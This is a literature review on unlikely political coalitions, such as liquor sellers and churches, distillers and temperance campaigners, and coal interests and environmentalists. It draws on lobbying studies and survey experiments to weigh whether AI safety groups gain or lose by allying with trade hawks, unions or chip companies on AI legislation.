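Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, studied coalitions in campaigns over county bans on alcohol sales. Many Arkansas counties have such bans, and residents must collect signatures from 38 percent of registered voters to force a vote on lifting one. Liquor stores in neighboring counties stand to lose customers if a ban is lifted, and churches oppose alcohol on principle. Campaign committees must disclose their donors, so Horpedahl could see who funded them.

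The signature requirement is so high that a petition that meets it almost certainly has enough support to win. Horpedahl counted 21 attempts to legalise alcohol sales across a county since 1993. Ten reached the ballot, and all passed. Opponents therefore have to stop a measure before the vote, usually by challenging signatures in court, and most churches can't raise enough money to pay the lawyers.

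The best comparison comes from Sharp County, which Horpedahl described in the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*. In 2008 liquor sellers and churches formed separate committees, which together spent 94.5 percent of their money on legal fees. The case went to the state supreme court, whose ruling left the petition to legalise liquor sales short of signatures. In 2012 the liquor sellers stayed out. The churches spent most of their money on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and the county legalised sales.

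| County and year | Money from liquor sellers | Contribution of religious opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | Little or none | Under $2,000 | Voters legalised sales |
| Sharp, 2008 | $56,000 | $18,000 | Never reached the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | None | $11,000 | Voters legalised sales |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 | Spoke to the press | Never reached the ballot |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 | Spoke to the press | Never reached the ballot |

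Of the 11 counties that legalised alcohol sales from 2006 to 2020, only Saline had a large, well-funded group of liquor sellers opposing legalisation. That group raised $157,500 in 2014, but the campaign for legalisation raised more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart.

These cases are good evidence that churches usually lose when they fight alone, but much weaker evidence of what churches add when liquor stores are spending money. Horpedahl could usually find a religious voice wherever the stores spent money, so there are hardly any cases of stores acting alone to compare with. Lawyers can also get signatures disqualified in court without any religious opposition to alcohol.

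The churches did make the campaigns look better. In Craighead County, liquor stores in two neighbouring counties paid for all of the official opposition, but the local television station interviewed the director of a religious group, the Arkansas Family Coalition. He called the people collecting signatures "a bunch of greedy carpet baggers". The station's coverage didn't mention the liquor stores' money. This is about as close as anyone has come to documenting the moral smoke screen in Shogren's model, though here the stores only benefited from the religious group's presence and didn't pay it.

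These cases also provide a little evidence about reputation. When the court merged the two Sharp County lawsuits in 2008, a member of the church group complained to a newspaper about rumours that it had taken alcohol money, and said they were false. The churches had only filed a suit similar to the liquor sellers'. A pastor in Jacksonville who had failed to raise money from local churches readily admitted an alliance with nearby liquor stores: "[The liquor stores] were honest with me, and I was honest with them." Horpedahl did not study whether either group's members or the public trusted it less afterwards.

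The churches and stores in Arkansas only had to stop a change to an existing ban, whereas AI safety advocates mostly want Congress to pass new laws. The nearest parallel in AI lobbying is the campaign against federal preemption, where unions and safety groups can both win by keeping a clause out of a bill.

### Distillers, temperance campaigners and the 1906 food law

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 is a better historical match because its supporters needed a new federal law. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2004) tried to separate the influence of producers, reformers and officials on its passage.

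Temperance campaigners and distillers of straight whiskey ended up on the same side. The distillers wanted labelling rules that would hurt the makers of cheaper blended whiskey. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, wanted patent medicines regulated because many contained it. Doctors wanted limits on patent medicines, which were dangerous and competed with doctors. Harvey Wiley, who ran the government's Bureau of Chemistry, wanted his bureau to enforce the law.

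Law and Libecap compared the Senate's February 1906 vote on the bill that became law with its March 1903 vote on whether to consider an earlier, very similar bill. They used a probit model to estimate how each feature of a senator's home state changed the probability of a yes vote.

In 1903, when 32 percent of the votes were in favour, senators from straight-whiskey states were 42 percentage points more likely to vote yes, other things equal. Senators from blended-whiskey states were 13 points less likely. Each extra dollar of patent medicine production per resident cut the probability by 14 percentage points. Senators from states with a stronger temperance union, as measured by its members' dues, were slightly more likely to vote yes, but the effect was not statistically significant.

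By 1906, 71 percent of the votes were in favour. The straight-whiskey effect had hardly changed, at 39 points. The blended-whiskey and patent medicine effects had shrunk to 2 and 4 points and were no longer significant. The temperance union's effect had become significant. A state one standard deviation above the average in dues was about 15 points more favourable, up from 5 points in 1903.

In between, Samuel Hopkins Adams had exposed the patent medicine trade in *Collier's* from October 1905, and Upton Sinclair had described the Chicago meat plants in *The Jungle*. Law and Libecap concluded that the press had roused consumers and made it politically damaging for senators to keep protecting the law's opponents. If so, the distillers' support may have been necessary but was not sufficient, since they had backed the bill just as strongly in 1903, when it failed, and the change came from the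 public. This fits Dwight Lee's argument that angry voters can have much of the influence that Yandle attributed to paying supporters.

The estimates for the two whiskey groups, however, rest on very few senators, at most six from the three blended-whiskey states and eight from the four straight-whiskey states. The two votes were also on different questions, and by 1906 President Roosevelt was pressing Republicans to support food and drug regulation. Comparing the two votes therefore cannot separate the effect of the journalists from everything else that changed in those three years.

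An industrial ally usually has a rival that also lobbies. In 1892 a pure food bill passed the Senate with strong support from corn and hog farmers, who wanted to use it against lard mixed with cottonseed oil. Cottonseed producers then stopped it in the House. By 1900 two groups of baking powder makers were so opposed that any wording would offend one of them. Nvidia similarly became an opponent of the safety groups that backed the GAIN AI Act.

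After 1906 neither the distillers nor the temperance campaigners got quite what they had wanted. Wiley enforced the law in ways that favoured straight whiskey, but he resigned a few years later, and his successors were career officials without ties to the distillers. Patent medicines largely escaped enforcement because from 1912 the bureau had to prove intent to defraud to win a conviction. The bureau was more effective where companies also gained from its work, for instance when it certified the quality of their products. Law and Libecap base this part of their argument on histories of the bureau, not on their regressions. These histories suggest that an ally that funds a campaign may shape the text of a law without controlling the agency that enforces it.

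### Whether varied coalitions win

Political scientists usually count and classify a coalition's members without asking who is sincere. Two early studies, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2004) and Haider-Markel (2006), found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, or did worse. Later researchers asked which coalitions succeed.

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on unlikely partners in American social policy, gives the main reasons to expect mixed coalitions to lobby more effectively. Different kinds of organisations can reach different legislators, and their agreement suggests that a proposal has broad appeal. Mixed coalitions are also harder to hold together, so legislators can take the effort of doing so as a sign that the members are committed.

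Lorenz tested a version of this idea on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and summarised the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Lorenz used MapLight's records of which groups publicly supported or opposed each bill, and counted a bill as successful if a committee marked it up or sent it on to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far.

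Lorenz's study of Congress found that bills with supporters from many different industries and causes were substantially more likely to be considered in committee. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things equal. Supporters' campaign contributions made a trivial and statistically insignificant difference. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and use a varied coalition as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. Varied coalitions had a greater advantage when different parties controlled the chambers of Congress and the White House, since a bill must then satisfy a wider range of people.

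Lorenz's finding about money fits poorly with Yandle's theory, in which the bootleggers pay the politicians. It doesn't refute the theory, because companies can also spend money in ways other than contributions through political action committees, and a legislative committee's decision to consider a bill is an early step. But it gives a safety group some reason to think that an ally's range of contacts matters more than its money, at least at that stage.

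Most research on lobbying over regulations uses the public comment process. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues a final version, so a researcher can check whether the rule moved closer to what a group asked for. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee 2012) found that coalitions had influence when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information.

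Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but did not favour those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Bigger and richer coalitions had more influence.

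In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2022) studied groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. The variety of a coalition's members and its finances predicted these groups' influence, but working in a coalition did not in itself. Their position is closer to that of a small safety group, which has few resources of its own. The finding suggests that adding another signature to a letter achieves little if the signatories all resemble one another.

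Before an agency can issue an important rule, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews it, and lobbyists also try to influence rules at this stage. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. They had predicted that lobbying would have the most influence where groups agreed.

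*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) covers 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that drew a lot of lobbying, coalitions that mixed business associations with campaigning groups and others were significantly more likely than uniform ones to get the policy they wanted, but they were less likely to do so on issues that drew little lobbying.

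Attention here means attention from other lobbyists, which may differ from the public's. Junk argued that when many advocates are competing, politicians worry more about making a decision that lacks broad support, and the members of a mixed coalition have more reason to settle their differences. On an issue with few lobbyists, working together is still difficult, but politicians don't much care who agrees.

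Nvidia, its customers, trade hawks and safety groups all take an interest in chip exports, so this looks like the kind of issue on which Junk's results favour an unlikely alliance. A technical clause on reporting rules or whistleblowers might interest only safety groups, and on such a clause a safety group could do better with similar partners or alone.

The coalitions in Dwidar's 2021 article had more influence on rules that drew less attention. This finding is compatible with Junk's, despite the apparent conflict, because it is about coalitions in general rather than the advantage of mixed coalitions over uniform ones. American agencies and European governments may also respond to different things, and no one has yet run both tests on the same set of decisions.

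These studies rarely use "diverse" as an advocate would. Dwidar's measure is based on the kinds of organisation in a coalition, and Lorenz's on the industries and causes those organisations represent. A joint letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass is politically surprising, but both are Washington policy nonprofits. A letter from a safety group, a union and a chip buyer would be more diverse by either measure. Dwidar's result on bipartisan coalitions is also a reason not to expect much from a politically surprising pairing alone, at least with regulators.

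### Groups choose their fights

All these comparisons have a weakness that researchers call selection, because coalitions do not form around bills at random. Organisations join campaigns they think will succeed, and a proposal that is already popular attracts many kinds of supporters.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a committee receives 100 bills. Half are popular and have a 40 percent chance each of clearing the committee, and the rest have a 5 percent chance each. Varied coalitions form behind 30 of the popular bills and 5 of the unpopular ones, but have no effect on whether the bills clear. About 35 percent of the bills with varied coalitions will clear the committee, compared with about 16 percent of the others. A researcher who did not know which bills were popular would conclude that a varied coalition more than doubles a bill's chances.

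Lorenz's explanation makes this problem harder to dismiss. If chairs read a varied coalition as a sign that a bill is viable, the bill must often have been viable already, and the data look the same whether the chair learned this from the coalition or already knew it. Lorenz compared varied coalitions with large ones and well-funded ones, which should also gather behind popular bills but did not show the same advantage. This supports Lorenz's explanation but doesn't settle the matter. MapLight also tended to record positions on prominent bills, so the sample may leave out the less prominent issues on which Junk found that variety hurts.

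Selection can also hide a real effect. Groups that expect an easy win may not bother to find partners, so coalitions tend to form for the hardest fights and lose many of them, even if working together improves their chances each time. This may partly explain why the earliest studies found no benefit from coalitions.

Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, which estimates how cases entered the sample together with the outcome, and adjusts the outcome estimates for selection. How well this works depends on how accurately the model describes what drives selection. McLaughlin and colleagues looked for an instrument, something that affects regulation only by changing lobbying, but could not find a plausible one.

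The most convincing evidence would come from an ally that left for reasons unrelated to the bill, such as bankruptcy mid-campaign. Sharp County comes close, since the same churches fought the same proposal first with liquor stores as allies and then without them. But Horpedahl could not find out why the stores stayed out in 2012. If they stayed out because they expected the churches to lose, their absence did not cause the defeat.

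### What counts as a win

The studies' measures of success would also overstate the achievements of a coalition that had conceded too much. Lorenz counted committee action as success, so the Chip Security Act would qualify once a House committee approved it, though its supporters were still looking for a way to enact it months later. Haeder and Yackee counted changes to a rule during review, but a change can be trivial or can please only one member of the coalition.

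If a safety group weakens its bill to win over a chip company and a trade association, both the more varied coalition and the weaker bill make passage more likely. A study like Lorenz's would show an advantage for varied coalitions, but it would not measure the loss of protection against harm that Yandle's theory predicts.

*Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, uses a stricter test. Its author read a random sample of rules and coded by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. Even this test would miss a concession that a group made before the coalition wrote down what it wanted. To find such a concession, a researcher would need to know the group's position before the alliance, which in Washington is often recorded only in private drafts.

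None of these studies measures reputation. Junk names reputational risk as a drawback of teaming up with unlikely partners, but the study ends with the policy decision. The others treat each bill, rule or petition as a separate case and do not track what happened to its supporters afterward. If a group won one rule with a disreputable ally and officials then ignored its next five comments, the dataset would show one success and five unrelated failures.

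A researcher could follow groups instead of bills. Lobbying records and public comments go back more than twenty years, so one could compare how often officials adopted a group's recommendations before and after its first joint letter with an industry, using similar groups that never signed one as a comparison. Selection would be a problem here too, because groups that are losing influence may be more likely to seek industrial allies. Experiments avoid this by showing people the same message from different allies, but they measure opinions within minutes and can't show how a group's reputation changes over years.

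## Experiments and surveys on how audiences judge unlikely allies

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly assigned groups of people the same proposal with different named supporters, then compare the groups' opinions of it. Most of these experiments survey the public, whereas safety groups mostly lobby legislators and officials.

When an ally supports a measure, the audience may be persuaded that the measure is good if the ally has a reason to oppose it, but may become suspicious if the ally stands to profit.

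### Advice from people with known leanings

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. In the model, a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because advisers who recommend something against their known leanings probably have a strong reason. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

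An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a chip bill would reduce the danger from AI. Let a be the share of useful bills that a given supporter endorses, and b the share of useless ones. By Bayes' rule, the legislator's belief after hearing the endorsement should be

0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6b)

| Supporter | Endorses useful bills (a) | Endorses useless bills (b) | Legislator's belief after the endorsement |
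|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 80 percent | 20 percent | 73 percent |
| Free-market think tank that dislikes most rules | 30 percent | 2 percent | 91 percent |
| Chip buyer that profits either way | 95 percent | 90 percent | 41 percent |
| Safety group that also does favours for its allies | 80 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent |

The think tank is the most persuasive because it rarely endorses anything. The legislator ignores the chip buyer's support, so it helps very little and does no harm. The last row shows one way an alliance could damage a safety group even if nobody dislikes the ally. If the group starts endorsing weak bills to keep its partners happy, a legislator learns much less from its endorsement.

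Calvert's argument also shows that an unlikely alliance need not involve an unlikely endorsement. Brad Carson and Oren Cass were a surprising pair to sign the letter on the GAIN AI Act, but Cass's signature was predictable because his think tank already wanted to limit chip sales to China. A trade hawk's support for a chip bill gives a legislator some reason to think the bill would hold back Chinese AI, but hardly any reason to think it would prevent a catastrophe. Support from a company that sells chips to China, or a hawk's support for strict rules on American laboratories, would have been surprising.

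The model still gives a good argument for such allies. Calvert found that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should seek advice that leans towards the view they already hold. A senator who dislikes regulation expects a safety group to want more of it, so the group's support for a rule changes little. If a conservative think tank the senator trusts supports the same rule, the senator has a reason to reconsider.

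### A Republican's word on "death panels"

Opponents of President Obama's health care law said it would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, tested denials of this rumour from unlikely sources. Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online in 2010, two months after the law passed. Some answered questions without reading anything. Others read a news story with the rumour alone, or with a denial from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people. Two more versions of the story included that denial and a quotation from either Senator John Isakson, a Republican, or Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat. Both men had helped to draft the provision behind the rumour. In a separate test with 1,354 people, the denials were equally strong whoever gave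 them.

These are the results for the 876 people who passed two checks that they were reading carefully:

| What participants read | Rejected the rumour | Supported the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 percent | 51 percent |
| Rumour only | 46 percent | 42 percent |
| Rumour and neutral denial | 60 percent | 46 percent |
| The same, plus the Republican | 69 percent | 48 percent |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 60 percent | 37 percent |

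The Republican's denial worked best among both Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that people weren't just following their own party. Adding the Democrat did not make the denial of the rumour more persuasive, and support for the law was lower than with the neutral denial alone, so an ally who says what everybody expects may be worse than no ally.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 9-point gap between the Republican and the Democrat on the rumour was not statistically significant, though the 11-point gap in support for the law was. Among all participants, including the careless readers, the three denials worked about equally well. When Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again about a week later, the Republican's denial had lost about 10 points and the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

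Isakson also denied a claim that helped his own party, which few coalition partners do. A trade hawk who backs a chip control, by contrast, gives up nothing. The closest parallel in AI policy would be an executive at a leading laboratory who asked for rules that would cost the laboratory money and would not burden its rivals more.

### Partners who stand to profit

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) studied the opposite effect in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*. They told each of 526 Americans about an imaginary research project on whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. One or more of four partners would run the project: Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. This gave 15 possible combinations. Participants rated how fair the partnership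 would be, for instance whether it would hide unwelcome findings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The Union of Concerned Scientists scored 5.42 for fairness on its own and 4.18 with Kellogg's, while Kellogg's alone scored 3.64. Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 and including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41. In a second experiment, with 627 people and a project on genetically modified grain, the company lowered the score by 0.73 and the nonprofit raised it by 0.27. The company therefore gained some respectability from the nonprofit, as in Shogren's "moral smoke screen", but in both experiments the nonprofit raised the score by less than half as much as the company lowered it. Kellogg's was also a favorable choice of company, since students in an earlier test had liked it better than similar firms.

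Participants who thought a partnership unfair were less willing to act on its research and less likely to want the government to act on it. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived fairness accounts for nearly all of the company's effect on these responses, though the design cannot prove that perceived fairness caused them. When 222 other people described the trans fat project's strengths and weaknesses in their own words, 77 percent of those whose version included Kellogg's made a negative comment, compared with 28 percent of the rest.

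Adding more disinterested partners may help. Kellogg's, the nonprofit and Purdue together scored 4.82, not significantly different from the nonprofit alone. But only 26 people rated that combination, and the researchers found no substantial sign that the effect of one partner depended on the others. This is weak evidence that adding a university to a safety coalition would offset the effect of a chip company's involvement.

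Polls on charities show a similar pattern. GlobeScan's *Increased misgivings about NGO-corporate partnerships in major emerging economies* (2012) reports that 53 percent of people across 23 countries said they would respect a charity less if it chose a company as a partner. Most also said they would respect the company more. In China, the share who would think less of the charity rose from 46 percent in 2003 to 78 percent in 2012. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and they may well be harsher on an abstract partnership than on one involving a charity they like. In *The Effect of Corporate–Nonprofit Partnerships on Intention to Donate and Volunteer*, Wang and Shumate ran two experiments on news of such partnerships, with about 970 people each, and summed up the lesson as "It's the Why Not the What". If that carries over to politics, a safety group could benefit from explaining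 publicly why it is working with an ally.

### When the messenger makes no difference

Experiments that ask people about a policy, rather than about its supporters, have found much smaller effects. In *How interest groups influence public opinion*, Dür (2018) gave 6,826 people in three countries arguments about a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, and varied which interest group made them. The arguments changed people's opinions regardless of which group made them, even though a question straight afterwards showed that people remembered the source.

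*Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of support from a mixed coalition. In 2022 the researchers asked 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom about subsidies for electric cars and a carbon tax. Some participants learned that Greenpeace supported the policy, and others learned that Greenpeace supported it together with business associations, trade unions and other groups. Other versions added a public protest or named no supporter. Participants said how they would vote in a referendum and could sign a letter that the team passed on to the responsible minister.

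The coalition was no more persuasive than Greenpeace alone. For the car subsidy, an anonymous flyer worked as well as one endorsed by either. For the carbon tax, which costs people money, an endorsement by Greenpeace alone made people more likely to send a supportive letter, but the coalition's endorsement did not. Hearing about any of the supporters did make people think the car subsidy was more popular, by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

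A Danish field experiment found that a partner could even weaken a campaign. For *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?*, Junk and Rasmussen worked with Denmark's largest consumer organisation on a campaign about privacy and internet-connected devices such as smart televisions. They sent material to more than 5,000 people, some of it from the consumer organisation alone and some also carrying the logo of an association of IT professionals. The campaign made people more likely to say they would check how a product handles their data, but didn't change their attitudes to the issue. It worked better without the association's logo, although the association had relevant expertise and no obvious interest in misleading anyone.

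These results don't necessarily contradict the Kellogg's experiments, because the researchers measured different things. Besley and colleagues asked whether a partnership was fair, and dropped participants who couldn't recall who was in it, while Hartmann and colleagues asked whether a policy was good. An ally may therefore lower people's opinion of a group without changing their opinion of its bill. If so, a safety group that polls only on the bill will miss the harm its alliances do to its reputation.

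Hartmann and colleagues also note that their result differs from the lobbying studies, in which varied coalitions tend to do better. They suggest that a coalition may send a stronger signal to policymakers than to the public. That is plausible if, as Phinney argues, legislators notice the effort a mixed coalition takes. But the difference could also come from the selection problem in the lobbying studies, and experiments on voters can't show which explanation is right.

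### Protection in the name of a public aim

Many people already support trade restrictions for reasons that have nothing to do with their own jobs. Bechtel, Bernauer and Meyer (2012), in *The green side of protectionism*, used Swiss survey data to argue that people judge trade partly by its expected effect on the environment. The respondents who worried most about the environment tended to be more protectionist. In terms of Hillman and Ursprung's model, a protectionist candidate could win these voters' support even though they gain nothing from a tariff.

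The link between environmental concern and views on trade varies by country. *Trade and/or environmental protection?* (Bernauer and Nguyen, 2015) used surveys and experiments in Costa Rica, Nicaragua and Vietnam and found that people with greener views were more supportive of freer trade. A newer study states its finding in its title, *Environmental Concern Leads to Trade Skepticism on the Political Left and Right* (Rudolph, Quoß and colleagues, 2022). If this link exists on both sides of politics, a campaign that combines a public aim with trade protection could attract voters outside the usual green constituency.

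"Fair traders" want to restrict trade with countries that have poor labour or environmental standards or abuse human rights. They don't seem to be protectionists using the environment as an excuse, since Sean Ehrlich's article on American surveys, *The Fair Trade Challenge to Embedded Liberalism*, found that the two groups tend to have opposite characteristics. Ehrlich's later book, *The Politics of Fair Trade* (2018), examined the question using opinion surveys in the United States and the European Union and votes in Congress. *The Multisided Threat to Free Trade* (Ehrlich and Gahagan, 2023) summarises the book as finding that fair traders tend to be richer, better educated and overwhelmingly on the left, while protectionists have lower incomes and less education and come from both sides.

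Protectionists and fair traders would also accept different compromises. Compensation for workers who lose their jobs to imports can win over protectionists, but it is unlikely to sway fair traders, who object to conditions abroad. Ehrlich recommends trade agreements with enforceable standards to win their support. Asking which compromises people would accept would help to sort supporters of chip controls too. Somebody who fears a catastrophe might give up some controls in return for a safety agreement with China that inspectors could verify. Somebody who wants American dominance would see little reason to, so the two would be allies only until China offered such an agreement.

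Public support of this kind can also shrink quickly. In the American surveys that Ehrlich used, fair traders fell from about 30 percent of people in 2006 to about 20 percent in 2008, during the financial crisis, while protectionists grew from about 40 percent to about half. Ehrlich and Gahagan argue that people attend less to ethical concerns when they worry about money. On that view, a recession would bring AI safety groups more labor protectionists and fewer people who support rules out of concern for humanity.

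Public support for protectionism is not very stable either. Ehrlich and Gahagan also used a survey of the same 2,595 Americans in 2016 and 2020. Of those who opposed free trade in 2016, only 19 percent still did four years later, and 31 percent had come to favour it. Ehrlich and Gahagan attribute the change to Donald Trump's campaign, which attacked trade in 2016 and mostly talked about other things in 2020. They compared only two dates, so other explanations are possible. Still, a bill that relies on public anger at foreign competition may lose that support when politicians stop talking about trade.

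None of this shows whether a public aim makes people support a restriction they would otherwise reject. Surveys can show that the same person worries about the environment and dislikes imports. A better test would be to describe the same tariff to everyone and vary only the reason given for it.

### Which reasons for AI rules already appeal to the public

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of made-up proposals for AI rules whose features varied at random, which allows researchers to measure how much each feature matters. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, left the rules to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

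People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. They preferred safety whether the proposal covered the workplace, policing or war. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Left-right ideology made no difference to what people wanted from the rules.

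This suggests that an American safety group doesn't need an economic argument to win over the public. Americans in the same survey had no clear preference between national and international rules, so there is no sign that they need a nationalist argument either.

The experiment bears less directly on coalitions because no proposal had a named supporter, "safety" covered issues such as surveillance and job loss as well as weapons, and "innovation" is not the same as beating China or protecting jobs. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else did, and congressional staff probably resemble them more than they resemble the average voter. A safety group might therefore find the China argument useful in Senate offices even if it wins no additional public support.

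The results are less encouraging for alliances with unions. Respondents preferred government rules to industry's own rules for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace, where unions most want the government to act. Support for regulation did not differ significantly by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg think worries about jobs may be widely shared rather than concentrated among the workers most at risk. If they are right, a union's main value to a safety group is its organisation and political contacts, more than a separate bloc of worried voters.

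### Testing whether people still believe the next warning

None of these experiments tests whether people become less likely to believe a safety group's warnings after it joins a protectionist alliance. Besley and colleagues came closest, but they asked about the partnership itself, on the same day, and never showed participants the nonprofit acting alone afterwards.

A direct test would need two stages. In the first, participants would read one of six versions of a short news story about a safety group that supports a chip export bill. The group would appear alone, with a trade hawk organisation, or with a company that would get more chips under the bill, and it would cite either catastrophic risk or competition with China as its reason. About a month later, all participants would read the same warning from the group on another subject, such as a new model that could help people make biological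 weapons. Researchers would then ask them how likely the danger is, whether the government should act, and how much they trust the group.

Experiments need to vary the ally and the reason separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four texts, including pieces by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The texts differed in both author and argument, so either could have caused a difference in the experts' reactions. In the proposed experiment, if people doubt the group's later warning whenever the group has talked about China, even without the company, the message caused the doubt. If they doubt the warning whenever the company was involved, whatever reason the group gave, the ally caused it.

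Some participants should read the later warning with no name attached. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an alliance had made the group less believable than an unnamed source, or only less believable than it was before. Researchers should also report the results by party, because an alliance with hawks might make the group more believable to Republicans and less believable to Democrats, and the average would hide both changes.

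The experiment would have to be large. If half of the participants would normally believe the warning, researchers would need about 1,560 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Six versions would require about 9,400 people at the second stage. Only about 60 percent of the people Berinsky contacted again took part, and at that rate the first stage would need nearly 16,000. Detecting a fall of 3 points would take almost three times as many.

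Even then, the experiment would measure the public's trust, not that of the few hundred legislators, aides and officials who matter most to a bill. They are too few for such an experiment to detect a small change, and they already know a good deal about the groups that lobby them, including what opponents say about those groups. A smaller experiment with state legislators or their staff could at least show whether a large effect exists, and researchers could run it before the next fight over chips leads everyone involved to take sides.

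## Environmental rules written with industrial allies

Environmental groups and industries have been winning American laws together since the 1970s, long enough to judge some of those laws by their results. Yandle illustrated his theory with three examples. Miners and environmentalists lobbied together for a 1977 rule on coal-fired power plants. Corn growers used an environmental argument to support the subsidy for corn ethanol. Environmentalists secured the logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl, and timber companies profited without any known agreement between the two groups.

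### How eastern coal and environmentalists joined forces

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat. A utility could meet the limit by burning high-sulfur coal from the East or Midwest and installing a scrubber, a chemical plant that cleans the exhaust, or by burning low-sulfur coal from the West, often without a scrubber. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana increasingly bought western coal, and eastern mines lost customers.

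Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School described the alliance between environmental groups and eastern coal interests in a 1980 article, "Beyond the New Deal", which they expanded into the book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). According to *The Clean Air Act*, Regulation's summary of the article, Congress had to decide in 1976 and 1977 whether to lower the 1.2-pound limit and whether to make every new plant use a scrubber. Environmental groups most wanted both, but utilities and eastern coal interests united against this. Environmentalists and eastern coal both opposed leaving the rules unchanged. The realistic choice was therefore between a lower limit with optional scrubbers, which would have helped western coal, and the old limit with compulsory scrubbers, which would protect eastern coal, and the environmental groups sided with eastern coal.

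The United Mine Workers and the National Clean Air Coalition lobbied together, and environmentalists adopted the miners' arguments. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern coal was "having a hard time getting a market" because western coal was so cheap. A representative of the Natural Resources Defense Council objected that the trains carrying western coal east used a lot of oil.

Environmentalists had their own reasons to want scrubbers. They wanted to keep the air clean in the West, where a plant that scrubbed local low-sulfur coal would emit far less than the limit. Years of lawsuits had also taught them to prefer a machine that anyone could see. Utilities had proposed to clean up only during periods of heavy pollution, which outsiders would have found hard to check. Crandall pointed out in *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984) that a utility can't fake installing a $200 million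 machine, and that a change of government is unlikely to lead to its removal. AI safety groups that want location checks built into chips prefer hardware to promises for a similar reason.

Crandall counted a third partner, the members of Congress from the old industrial states, who wanted to stop factories moving to the South and West. A 1978 EPA study forecast that the scrubber requirement would raise electricity rates by up to 11 percent in the Southwest but only 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest.

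The coalition accepted vaguer wording in the law rather than asking Congress to vote on a plain requirement that every new plant install a scrubber. Sympathetic House staff filled the committee report, which agencies and courts use to interpret a law, with calls to protect eastern coal. The bill itself included language favouring "locally available coal". Ackerman and Hassler warned that committee reports like this one can give authority to positions that would lose a straightforward vote.

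### What a percentage requirement does

The 1977 law called for new plants to remove a set percentage of their sulfur dioxide as well as to stay under a limit. A plant's emissions depend on both the coal and the scrubber:

emissions = S × (1 − r)

S is the sulfur dioxide that the coal would release without a scrubber, and r is the share that the scrubber removes. The sulfur content of American coal varies by a factor of ten, so a scrubber that removes 70 percent can leave anything from 0.3 to 3 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU. Under a simple limit on emissions, a utility can choose the cheapest combination of S and r. Once the government fixes r, a utility saves nothing on equipment by buying cleaner coal.

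The example in the table, a Midwestern utility building a new plant, shows how this protected the eastern mines. Smith and Randle (1981), in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, estimated that low-sulfur coal typically cost 20 percent more than high-sulfur coal. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Choice | Cost per unit of heat | Pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU | Meets the 1.2-pound limit | Also meets a 90 percent reduction rule |
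|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local high-sulfur coal, no scrubber | $30 | 5.0 | No | No |
| Local high-sulfur coal, scrubber | $45 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Western low-sulfur coal, no scrubber | $36 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
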